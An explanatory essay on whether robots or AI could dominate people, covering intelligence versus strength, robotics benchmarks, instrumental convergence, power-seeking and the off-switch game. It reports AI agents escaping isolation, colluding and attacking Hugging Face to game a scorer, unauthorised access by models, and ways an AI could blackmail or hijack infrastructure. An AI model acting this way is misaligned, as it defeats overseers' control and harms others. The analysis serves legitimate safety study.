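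Some philosophers object that Pettit's view makes domination far too common, because any driver could run over a pedestrian and a few neighbours could overpower the person next door. In "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017), Thomas Simpson argues that a large enough group could always overpower an individual regardless of the law, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense.

Matthew Kramer makes a different objection in "Liberty and Domination" (2008), using the example of a gentle giant. The giant is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone in his community and could easily become its tyrant, but he dislikes the idea and goes to live quietly in the hills. Kramer thinks the others lose little freedom, because their freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere. By this standard, the woman with the robot is free if its maker is very unlikely to misuse it.

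Pettit replies that if a low probability of interference were enough for freedom, slaves could free themselves by flattering their masters. That is a good answer to Kramer, but it doesn't deal with Simpson's crowd. The obvious solution is to treat domination as a matter of degree, which depends on how much someone could do to you, how easily, and what consequences they would face. A driver who runs someone over will probably go to prison. A crowd has to assemble and agree before it can overpower anyone. A robot maker might need only a few engineers and one update to change the behaviour of every robot it has sold, so its customers have a stronger complaint against it than a pedestrian has against drivers.

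## Whether intelligence matters more than strength

Being smarter can give power over far more people than being stronger, because money, orders and lies can reach people on the other side of the world. But even a mind that could outwit everyone would need bodies, either its own or people's, to mine copper and repair power lines.

### The gorilla problem

Kevin Warwick, then a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that dominance depends on intelligence. He reasoned that humans are the dominant form of life on Earth because of their intelligence, that machines could fairly soon become more intelligent than humans, and that machines would then become dominant.

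Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the idea that intelligence matters more than strength in *Human Compatible* (2019). His "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves. The ancestors of gorillas and people split about ten million years ago. Gorillas ended up much stronger, but they now survive only where people leave them enough forest. Most of the people who harmed them were clearing land or hunting for meat, not trying to rule over them.

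People overcame stronger animals through planning, tools and cooperation. A hunter who knows that an animal drinks at dusk can dig a pit on its path beforehand. A spear lets him wound it from beyond its reach. Language lets twenty hunters agree on who will drive the animal towards the pit, and teach the method to their children, who may improve it. Tools and methods therefore accumulate over generations, while the strength of an animal such as a gorilla stays about the same.

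Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect an AI much cleverer than people to win any conflict by means that people can't foresee. They compare this to playing Stockfish, a leading chess program, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. They also compare people to the Aztecs, who saw Spanish ships arrive and had no idea what the guns on board could do. They fear human extinction more than permanent rule by machines.

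### What the comparisons leave out

Both players in a chess game start with the same pieces. A grandmaster would beat the chess program Stockfish if Stockfish started without its queen and rooks. An AI with no money, land or legal rights would also start with far fewer resources than its opponents, and no one knows how much intelligence it would need to make up for this.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is better evidence for the value of technology and allies than for the value of intelligence. A reader commenting on an article in the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, points out that Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They brought weapons and diseases with them, and without modern tools they would have needed decades to make a gun. The Spanish commander, Hernán Cortés, also had thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. A very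 capable AI, however, might be good at getting both technology and allies.

Intelligence took a long time to give people control over gorillas. People with brains much like ours have existed for some 300,000 years, but gorillas' steepest losses came in roughly the last hundred, once people had guns, chainsaws and large populations. An AI could skip most of that delay because it learns from what people have already written, but it would still need access to those tools, which people own.

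Russell also assumes a capable body when he compares people with gorillas, since both have hands. Dolphins are clever too, but without hands they can't build a boat.

In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000), the philosopher Blay Whitby disputes the first step of Warwick's argument. He argues that if intelligence were enough to gain power, the most intelligent people would rule human societies, and they plainly don't. He suspects that academics overrate intelligence out of professional pride. Whitby accepts that robots could come to dominate people, but he objects to calling it inevitable, partly because nobody has shown that robots would want to.

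His evidence concerns differences in intelligence between people, which are small compared with the difference between a person and a gorilla. A physics professor and a prime minister can both read, handle money and plan for next year. The fact that the professor doesn't rule the country is weak evidence about a machine as far beyond both of them as they are beyond gorillas. It does suggest that an AI slightly cleverer than any person wouldn't gain power for that reason alone.

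The disagreement also depends on what counts as intelligence. Persuading voters and judging whom to trust are cognitive skills, and politicians are good at both. A machine better than people at these skills and at physics would have more of the skills that win power than the professor does. But it wouldn't automatically have political office, wealth or loyal friends.

Whitby also argued that machines would need enormous resources to acquire knowledge of the real world. This argument is much weaker now, because language models have learned a great deal about the world from text. They have less access to what people know but have never written down, such as how to adjust a particular machine in a particular factory.

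### How an AI could act without a body

An AI that wanted a parcel moved across a city could break into a delivery company's computers and change the address, or it could pay a courier. Either way, a person would carry the parcel without needing to know who sent it or why.

Readers of Understanding AI suggest several ways an AI could influence people without physical force. It could earn money from remote work and use it to hire people in cities where it has no machines. It could break into someone's email and blackmail them. Workers in automated warehouses already follow software instructions on what to pick and pack, so an AI that controlled the software could send goods wherever it chose. An AI that controlled a popular map service could direct drivers into traffic jams or keep them away from polling stations.

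An AI without a body can already get physical work done legally, such as stacking shelves, by managing people. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, manages two human employees. The start-up Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. But the company's founders signed the lease and monitor what Luna does, and they could presumably cancel the card at any time.

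An agent would have to bargain well to rule people through money, and an earlier one from the same company bargained badly. It ran a vending machine at Anthropic's offices, where it at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let the staff talk it into steep discounts.

### Why money might not buy an army

Lee doubts that even a far more capable AI could use hired help to dominate the world. In the discussion at Understanding AI, he imagines one with a trillion dollars and the mental capacity of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. A large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would realise what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which could take years,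 and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make many small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

This is a good argument against an AI that has to build everything in secret. It is much weaker if companies are already making millions of robots for ordinary work, because the AI could try to take over robots that already have permits. It also doesn't rule out mass killing. An engineered virus, which Yudkowsky and Soares use in their story of an AI takeover, requires a laboratory rather than an army. The AI would still need a way to keep the power stations running after the people who work there had died.

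Lee argues more broadly that software depends on people for physical work. When he wrote, few if any robots could fix overhead power lines, lay underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace broken servers. He therefore wants people to keep AI away from weapons and vital infrastructure, and considers this more useful than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI.

One reader replies that this would be very expensive, because it would give up much of what AI and robots could produce. Another would ban robots with human-level dexterity, since inspectors could recognise a skilful hand more easily than a hidden wireless connection. Both comments point to the same weakness in Lee's position, which is that people's physical work protects them only as long as they keep doing it, and companies can make money by automating it.

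### When AI could do without people

Lee discussed how long this protection might last with Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, appeared in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died. It would have to run and repair its power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then chips, and build the robots that do all this.

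Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median forecast is 50 years. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree partly about whether robots are held back by their bodies or their minds. Factories already make thousands of humanoids a year, and Cotra thinks these are not very useful mainly because their minds are poor. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If better minds arrived, AI could use the existing bodies immediately, and the question would then be how many it needed.

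Lee thinks robots' bodies are also far from good enough. He mentions the human hand, as Brooks does, but gives more weight to cost, energy use and repairs. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

A simple ratio shows why repairs matter so much to a fleet that has to maintain itself:

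share of labour spent on repairs = labour per repair ÷ working time between breakdowns

Suppose each robot in a fleet works for seven days before it breaks down. If a repair takes two days of another robot's labour, the fleet spends about 29% of its labour on repairs. If a repair takes seven days, repairs take up all of the fleet's labour, leaving none for mining or making chips. These figures are invented, and they leave out the work of making spare parts.

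Lee's caution comes from reporting on simpler robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where Starship delivered lunches with boxes on wheels that drove at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he can't think of a major breakthrough they needed. For humanoids, he expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the relevant human abilities and 100 million to a billion affordable robots. Annual doubling would take roughly that long, so he and Cotra may disagree less about how fast production could grow than about when that growth will start to matter.

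Unwritten knowledge could cause further delay. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. They would lack what thousands of workers in Taiwan know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. The robots in *R.U.R.* died out for much the same reason.

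Cotra has two replies. Companies will have trained AI on this knowledge already, because automating the work is profitable. And a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. The first reply is plausible for chip factories, which can't keep up with demand. It is less convincing for the thousands of minor suppliers those factories rely on, where automation would earn less. Cotra expects that automating those suppliers will require robots that can do almost any physical job.

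Cotra also considers whether very capable AI might bypass humanoids by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee finds it plausible that matching the human body would require a completely different technology, since no manufactured finger can heal a cut, but he expects it would take decades to develop. Both views are speculative, and there is little evidence to judge them by.

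### How many people an AI would need

An AI would have to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but it could rule people while still depending on them. Whether it could dominate them would depend more on how many people it needed and whether they could refuse to work for it.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She suggests a halfway stage in which millions of robots do most of the physical work and about a thousand people do the rest. The people would need no special skills, because they would wear cameras and earpieces and the AI would tell them what to do.

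Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society this way, ten years or more before robots could replace people completely. But he thinks it would need many more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions. Robots might do 99% of a job and still need a person nearby for the other 1%. If the AI needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine there. He also doubts that people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

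The number of workers an AI depends on makes a big difference. Tens of millions of workers in many countries could bring it down by refusing to work, if they managed to organise. A thousand people in one place would be much easier to threaten or bribe, and Cotra thinks takeover becomes a more serious danger once the number falls into the thousands. She would like researchers to work out the current number and track it.

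### The robot dog

Experiments since 2025 have tested how well AI can turn its knowledge into physical action. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight of the company's researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams of four. Each team got a four-legged robot and a day to make it fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own program to control it, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

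The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The other team was still stuck on this at lunchtime and eventually needed a hint. But that team wrote its control program faster, perhaps because it tried fewer things. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

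The Claude team also nearly ran the robot into the other team. It told the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The people made the error, and an AI that wrote the program exactly as they asked could have reproduced it.

With only two teams, a few unusually good programmers could have changed the result. All the participants used Claude every day at work, so the team without it lost a familiar tool, which may have exaggerated the difference.

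Anthropic repeated most of the tasks in 2026 without the human teams. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed one prompt and approved the commands from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average, and wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

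But Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball in roughly the right direction, but controlled it poorly. People using a hand controller had managed to fetch the ball after some practice, by watching it drift and correcting their next push. So Claude's enormous gain in speed was in programming, which language models were already good at, and much less in physical skill.

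### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a household errand that involves more common sense than programming. The robot was a wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The models chose actions such as driving, turning, taking a photo or sending a message, and ordinary navigation software did the rest. This let the researchers test the models' intelligence with hardly any physical demands on the robot.

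Six models attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the building.

| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
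| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in steps of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best results did not all come from one model. The highest average was 40%, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 95% for people. Sharrock and colleagues attributed the 60% for route planning to luck, because the models kept choosing points on the other side of walls and the robot happened to drift round the corner. One model sent a message that the butter had arrived and drove the robot away six seconds later. Another drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while trying to photograph them to warn people.

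The gap between people and models must have come mainly from their minds, because both controlled the same robot. This supports Cotra's side, at least for a task that needs no hands. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones control robots much better.

### Newer models, better controls

How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on what it has to decide for itself. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models several simulated bodies and several ways to control them. When the models had to choose every movement of a robot arm, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks. No model got a fallen humanoid to stand up. But models could steer a four-legged robot through simple surroundings when a separate pretrained network handled the walking.

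The models' slowness was a big part of the problem. Driving a legged robot's joints directly would take about 83 commands a second, and the models managed one every few seconds, so the researchers had to pause the simulation while the models produced each command. The models also lost track of where they were. A tool that let them point at an object and get its distance raised the best model's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. A model controlling a real robot mistook a table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot charging at the door.

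Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had advertised mainly for its skill with computers. The model did much better at direct control. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 95% of attempts, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements, and roboticists disagree over whether such models will replace smaller, faster ones made for robots. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only two of 20 attempts, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*.

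The same newspaper reports that researchers at Stanford and Caltech used Astra to direct a real Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot explored the room, threw away spoiled milk and fetched someone's tablets from a drawer without being told which drawer they were in. Astra planned what to do and where, and a gaming laptop calculated how the arms should move. The researchers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stood still while waiting for Astra's instructions, and its finger motors overheated with long use.

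*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports a broader test from November 2026 in which nine models controlled a simulated G1 while separate software kept it balanced. The original Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 on ten household and industrial jobs, and a version released less than three months later scored 71.0. Every model got full marks for finding its way round a warehouse. But none put any laundry in the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in total across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. They could move a box onto a shelf only by squeezing it between the robot's palms.

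Robots can also improve without a more intelligent model. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, engineers left the model unchanged and improved the software it used to send commands. Its success at standing three bottles upright rose from five of ten attempts to all ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Good judgement in conversation doesn't reliably carry over to controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that five Claude models nearly always behaved safely when they read about a situation but were much less safe when they controlled a simulated robot in it. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke mistakes, so this is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a real home. The models often misunderstood what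 was around them.

Whether a robot's intelligence or its body limits it more depends on the task. Recent models have quickly improved navigation and planning on unchanged bodies, which fits Cotra's view. Grasping has improved much less, and hands that overheat support Lee's view. None of these tests ran for months without a technician, so they provide almost no evidence about durability and repair costs, which worry Lee most.

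### Four combinations of body and mind

In the table below, a strong mind plans, persuades and invents better than the best people. No such mind exists, so the last two rows are hypothetical. The weak body in the third row includes the case of having no body.

| Combination | One person | A society | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak body, weak mind (the Butter-Bench robot) | Could trip someone up | No threat | No threat |
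| Strong body, weak mind (an industrial arm or a racing humanoid) | Could injure or kill, most likely by accident | Could add force to a human army but could not govern | No threat without people directing it |
| Weak body, strong mind (an AI on servers) | Could deceive, blackmail or hire someone | Could disrupt services, and might rule if it gained control of weapons and infrastructure | Might cause a catastrophe but would still need human labour |
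| Strong body, strong mind (a fleet of capable robots) | Could outwit and overpower someone | Could guard and police people without human helpers | Could rule permanently if it also made its own power, parts and chips |

Greater strength mainly changes what a robot can do to people nearby. Greater intelligence lets it affect people farther away, and can also make a weak body more dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes a test in which three models controlled the same two arms, which cost $2,999 each, and received harmful instructions such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. The arms were equally strong whichever model controlled them, but the results differed widely. MolmoAct2, a specialised robot model, completed six of the 71 tasks it attempted, while Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80 and Astra completed 60 of 97.

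Some evidence already exists for the third row's reach as well. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems, though such access falls far short of governing anyone.

The strongest reason to put intelligence first is that a capable mind can acquire a better body, by designing one, buying one or persuading people to build it. A strong body with a weak mind can't improve itself in the same way, but its owner can improve it very quickly by updating its software. If minds become highly capable before there are many robots, factories will need years to build the bodies, which gives people time to respond. If there are already millions of strong but stupid robots in homes and warehouses, an update could make all of them highly capable in a day.

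Today's largest models are too big to run inside a robot. They would have to control it over a network from a data centre, and people could cut the connection. A capable model small enough to run on the robot itself would remove that safeguard.

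## Whether a robot would try to dominate

Robots have no inborn urge to rule, but a robot could still seek control to finish an ordinary task. How likely this is depends on its aims, its chance of success, and what it would lose by failing. For a single robot, a stronger body changes these factors less than one might expect.

### Where the urge to dominate comes from

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence helps an animal or machine reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. Intelligence and the drive to dominate became linked in our ancestors because primates who used their intelligence to rise in the group had more offspring. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival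 instinct.

Zador and LeCun's evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Males and females of a species are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone explains it better.

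The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He compares the fear that robots will rule us to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He adds that a designed mind could just as easily be selfless, like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

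This argument is a good answer to Capek's Dr. Gall and Asimov's Susan Calvin, who assumed that superior robots would resent their masters. It also supports Whitby's complaint that nobody had shown robots would want to rule. But it rules out only one source of the motive. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* points out that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, something that never evolved might still acquire one in another way, just as planes can fly without having evolved.

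### Why a chess robot might resist being unplugged

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources at other people's expense unless its designers took special care. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains the reasoning with a robot built to win as many games as possible. It can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so a robot that plans ahead and compares possible futures will rank that future very low and look for ways to avoid it. More computing power would help it win, and money would buy more computing power.

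Staying switched on and gaining resources are instrumental goals: they help with almost any other aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagined an AI whose only task is to make at least one million paperclips. It takes over the world to keep recounting them and to make spares in case it has fallen short.

In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell worries that a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee would have a strong reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. He dismisses the Hollywood idea of spontaneously evil machines as silly.

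Some supposed instrumental goals are less well supported than others. Many writers also claim that a machine will protect its goals from change, since it would otherwise stop working towards them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. If that is right, a robot might have no reason to stop its owner from giving it a new task. But the objection doesn't apply to the chess robot's reason for staying plugged in.

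### LeCun and Russell argue it out

When LeCun shared his article on Facebook in 2019, Russell and several other researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

Russell described a simple decision problem in which a machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person nearby might switch it off, and the machine has a button that disables the person. The machine will always press the button, however small the risk from the person, and it needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so. If the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1% chance of switching the machine off, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1.

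LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine with such an aim and no safeguards. If the designers subtract 10 points for harming a person, pressing the button is worth −9, so the machine leaves the person alone. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but doesn't mean manufacturers will leave out the brakes. He also argued that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, that people could correct its objective when problems appeared, and that specialised machines could defeat one that went wrong.

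Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan, since they would retaliate. A robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation, he said, could instead protect its off switch with a force field and leave everyone unharmed. Russell found this alarming because he wants to prevent machines that nobody can switch off. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many exceptions to write each one into an objective. For example, a penalty for injury wouldn't stop a robot from locking its owner out of the room that contains the off switch.

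LeCun, who worked at Facebook, gave the best real example when he said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He saw this as proof that people can change a bad objective. Russell said it proved his own point, because a company full of clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right, since Facebook did correct the mistake, but only after the system had been running with it. That delay would matter more if the system could resist correction.

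Russell was right on the narrower point that a machine can have a reason to seek power without having an instinct for it. But his example gives little indication of how often real machines will have such a reason once designers add safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought the remaining disagreement might be about acceptable risk. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' aims right, while Russell would not.

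LeCun also assumed that engineers would write the objective and could edit it directly. Today's networks learn their behaviour from training, and engineers may not know exactly what a network has learned. The sprinting robot learned in training to raise its hands to its face, though nobody had asked for that posture.

Pinker thinks a brilliant machine would understand what people meant and so wouldn't make such blunders. This is hard to reconcile with his own argument that being smart is different from wanting something. A machine could understand perfectly what its owner meant and still not care, just as a swindler can understand his victims without caring what they want.

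### Is it worth trying?

A robot with some reason to seek control may still not have enough reason to try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the difference in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A machine must be able to make plans, follow them through and consider seizing power as an option. It must also care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. World power would be more useful to an AI that has five years to make a company grow than to a robot that has five minutes to fetch coffee, since the robot couldn't take over the world in that time.

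Such a machine would then compare its best plan for gaining control with its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but thinks she has only a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job. In simplified form, a machine would try for control only if:

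p × (G − H) − (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the chance of success, G is the value of having control, H is how much the machine objects to what it would have to do to gain it, F is how bad failure would be, and B is the value of the best alternative. With invented values of 100 for G, 20 for H, 50 for F and 10 for B, an attempt makes sense only if the chance of success is above 46%.

A stronger body affects these terms in different ways:

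| Term | One stronger robot | A large fleet of stronger robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | Higher in one room, still close to zero for a town | Could be much higher |
| Value of control (G) | Hardly changes | Hardly changes, unless the fighting wrecks what the robots wanted |
| Objection to the means (H) | Unchanged, though strength mainly adds violent options, which training is likely to discourage | Robots may find a route that avoids whatever they object to |
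| Cost of failure (F) | May rise, since people would scrap it and perhaps recall the whole model | May fall if a recall becomes too hard to carry out |
| Value of the alternative (B) | May rise, because it can do more of its job | May rise for the same reason |

A single strong robot is more likely to cause trouble by resisting one person than by trying to rule many people. Suppose that greater strength raises a lone robot's chance of taking over a town from 0.1% to 0.3%. That is still far below 46%, so the robot has no more reason to try than before. Strength could matter more for a smaller aim. If it raised the chance of keeping one person away from the off switch from 30% to 80%, a robot that had some reason to resist might now do so.

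A fleet of robots could become almost certain to succeed at taking control. The risk of failure would then hardly matter, and with many routes to choose from, the robots could probably find one they didn't object to. Even a slight preference for having control would be enough. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the essay, argues that the classic warnings about AI depend heavily on the assumption that taking control would be this easy. Bostrom's paperclip maker has almost nothing to gain from ruling the world, so its plan makes sense only if ruling the world has almost no downside for it.

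The robots in a fleet would also have to work together. Copies of one model might share the same goals, which would make this easier, but Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power for itself, like clones of a selfish psychopath.

One reader, commenting on the earlier version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, expects such machines to place almost no value on the peaceful alternative, because their aims would hardly overlap with ours. Setting that value, B, to zero in the example lowers the required chance of success from 46% to 38%. If the machine also lost nothing by failing, any chance of success would be enough. Robots' lack of fear of destruction is therefore not entirely reassuring, because a machine with nothing to lose is harder to deter.

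Carlsmith concludes that people can work on both a machine's aims and its opportunities, just as societies prevent theft partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it hard. Neither approach has to be perfect. In the example, raising H from 20 to 60 would raise the required chance of success from 46% to 67%.

### The off-switch game

A robot might also have a good reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can go ahead with an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

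Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. There is a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them away is worth +10 to her. There is a 40% chance that they are her tax records, in which case it is worth −10. The robot's options are worth:

- Throwing them away without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

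The robot does best by waiting for its owner's decision, because she knows which papers she needs and will stop it only when it is about to make a mistake. If it disabled the switch, it would lose the information her decision provides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

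The result weakens if the owner makes mistakes. Let e be the chance that she gives the wrong answer, whether the papers are rubbish or not:

value of letting her decide = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

The value of deferring falls to 2, the same as for acting without asking, when the owner's error rate, e, reaches 40%. So the robot should defer only while she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 95% sure that the papers were rubbish, it would stop deferring once her error rate passed 5%. If it were certain, it would ignore her whenever she had any chance of being wrong.

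A robot can be right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The danger is that a robot will wrongly treat an adult like the toddler. A robot less certain of what its owner wants would be less likely to make that mistake, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too unsure will keep asking and be of little use.

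Even a perfectly rational person may not get to make the final decision if the robot knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new system, while the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Code written for the new system crashes the old one, for a payoff of −5, while code written for the old system fails to run on the new one, for a payoff of −1. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one.

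If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always waits, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, they average 1.75. So the assistant sometimes bypasses the user even though they both want exactly the same thing. This problem would disappear if the two could share everything they know, but Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make the assistant defer less.

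The most important assumption is that the robot wants what is good for its owner. If it only wanted an empty table, her objection would be irrelevant to its goal, and it would have a reason to stop her from reaching the switch. The robot's strength isn't part of this calculation, so a strong robot that expects 6 from waiting and 2 from acting has no reason to use force. But if it expected more from acting, its strength would make it harder to stop, and a physical stop button would help only if someone could still reach it.

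### What software agents did in July 2026

Recent evidence about motive comes from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. None of these agents had a body. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the investigations that followed.

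METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most useful of these on motive. Three investigators, including Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, despite recognising that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

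The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for a way to cheat. They soon found one but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. According to METR, they apparently carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder's earlier report, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents had wanted to steal solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists that as one of their less common reasons.

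This looks a good deal like what Omohundro predicted. Agents with a narrow aim gained allies, information and access to other people's computers because these helped them pursue it. It also counts against LeCun's confidence that designers would build in adequate safeguards, since OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and failed.

But the evidence doesn't show a drive to dominate. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried hard to fool the scorer. Some ended their own runs to get information for the others, which would be surprising if they were bent on their own survival. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes the report's description of an agent that considered the activity malicious and refused to take part.

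The investigation has limits. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and those tools were often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may omit some of what led to its behaviour. Most of the activity came from one unusually persistent internal model, so other models might have behaved differently. However, The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

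A robot controlled by a similarly persistent model might force open a locked cupboard to get a tool it needed. Its strength would make it harder to stop, even if it was not trying to gain power over anyone.

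## People who could use robots to dominate others

A robot that follows orders could help someone dominate other people without wanting to itself. Rulers have always relied on soldiers, police and workers, who might refuse an order. If obedient robots did that work, a ruler could stay in power with the help of very few people.

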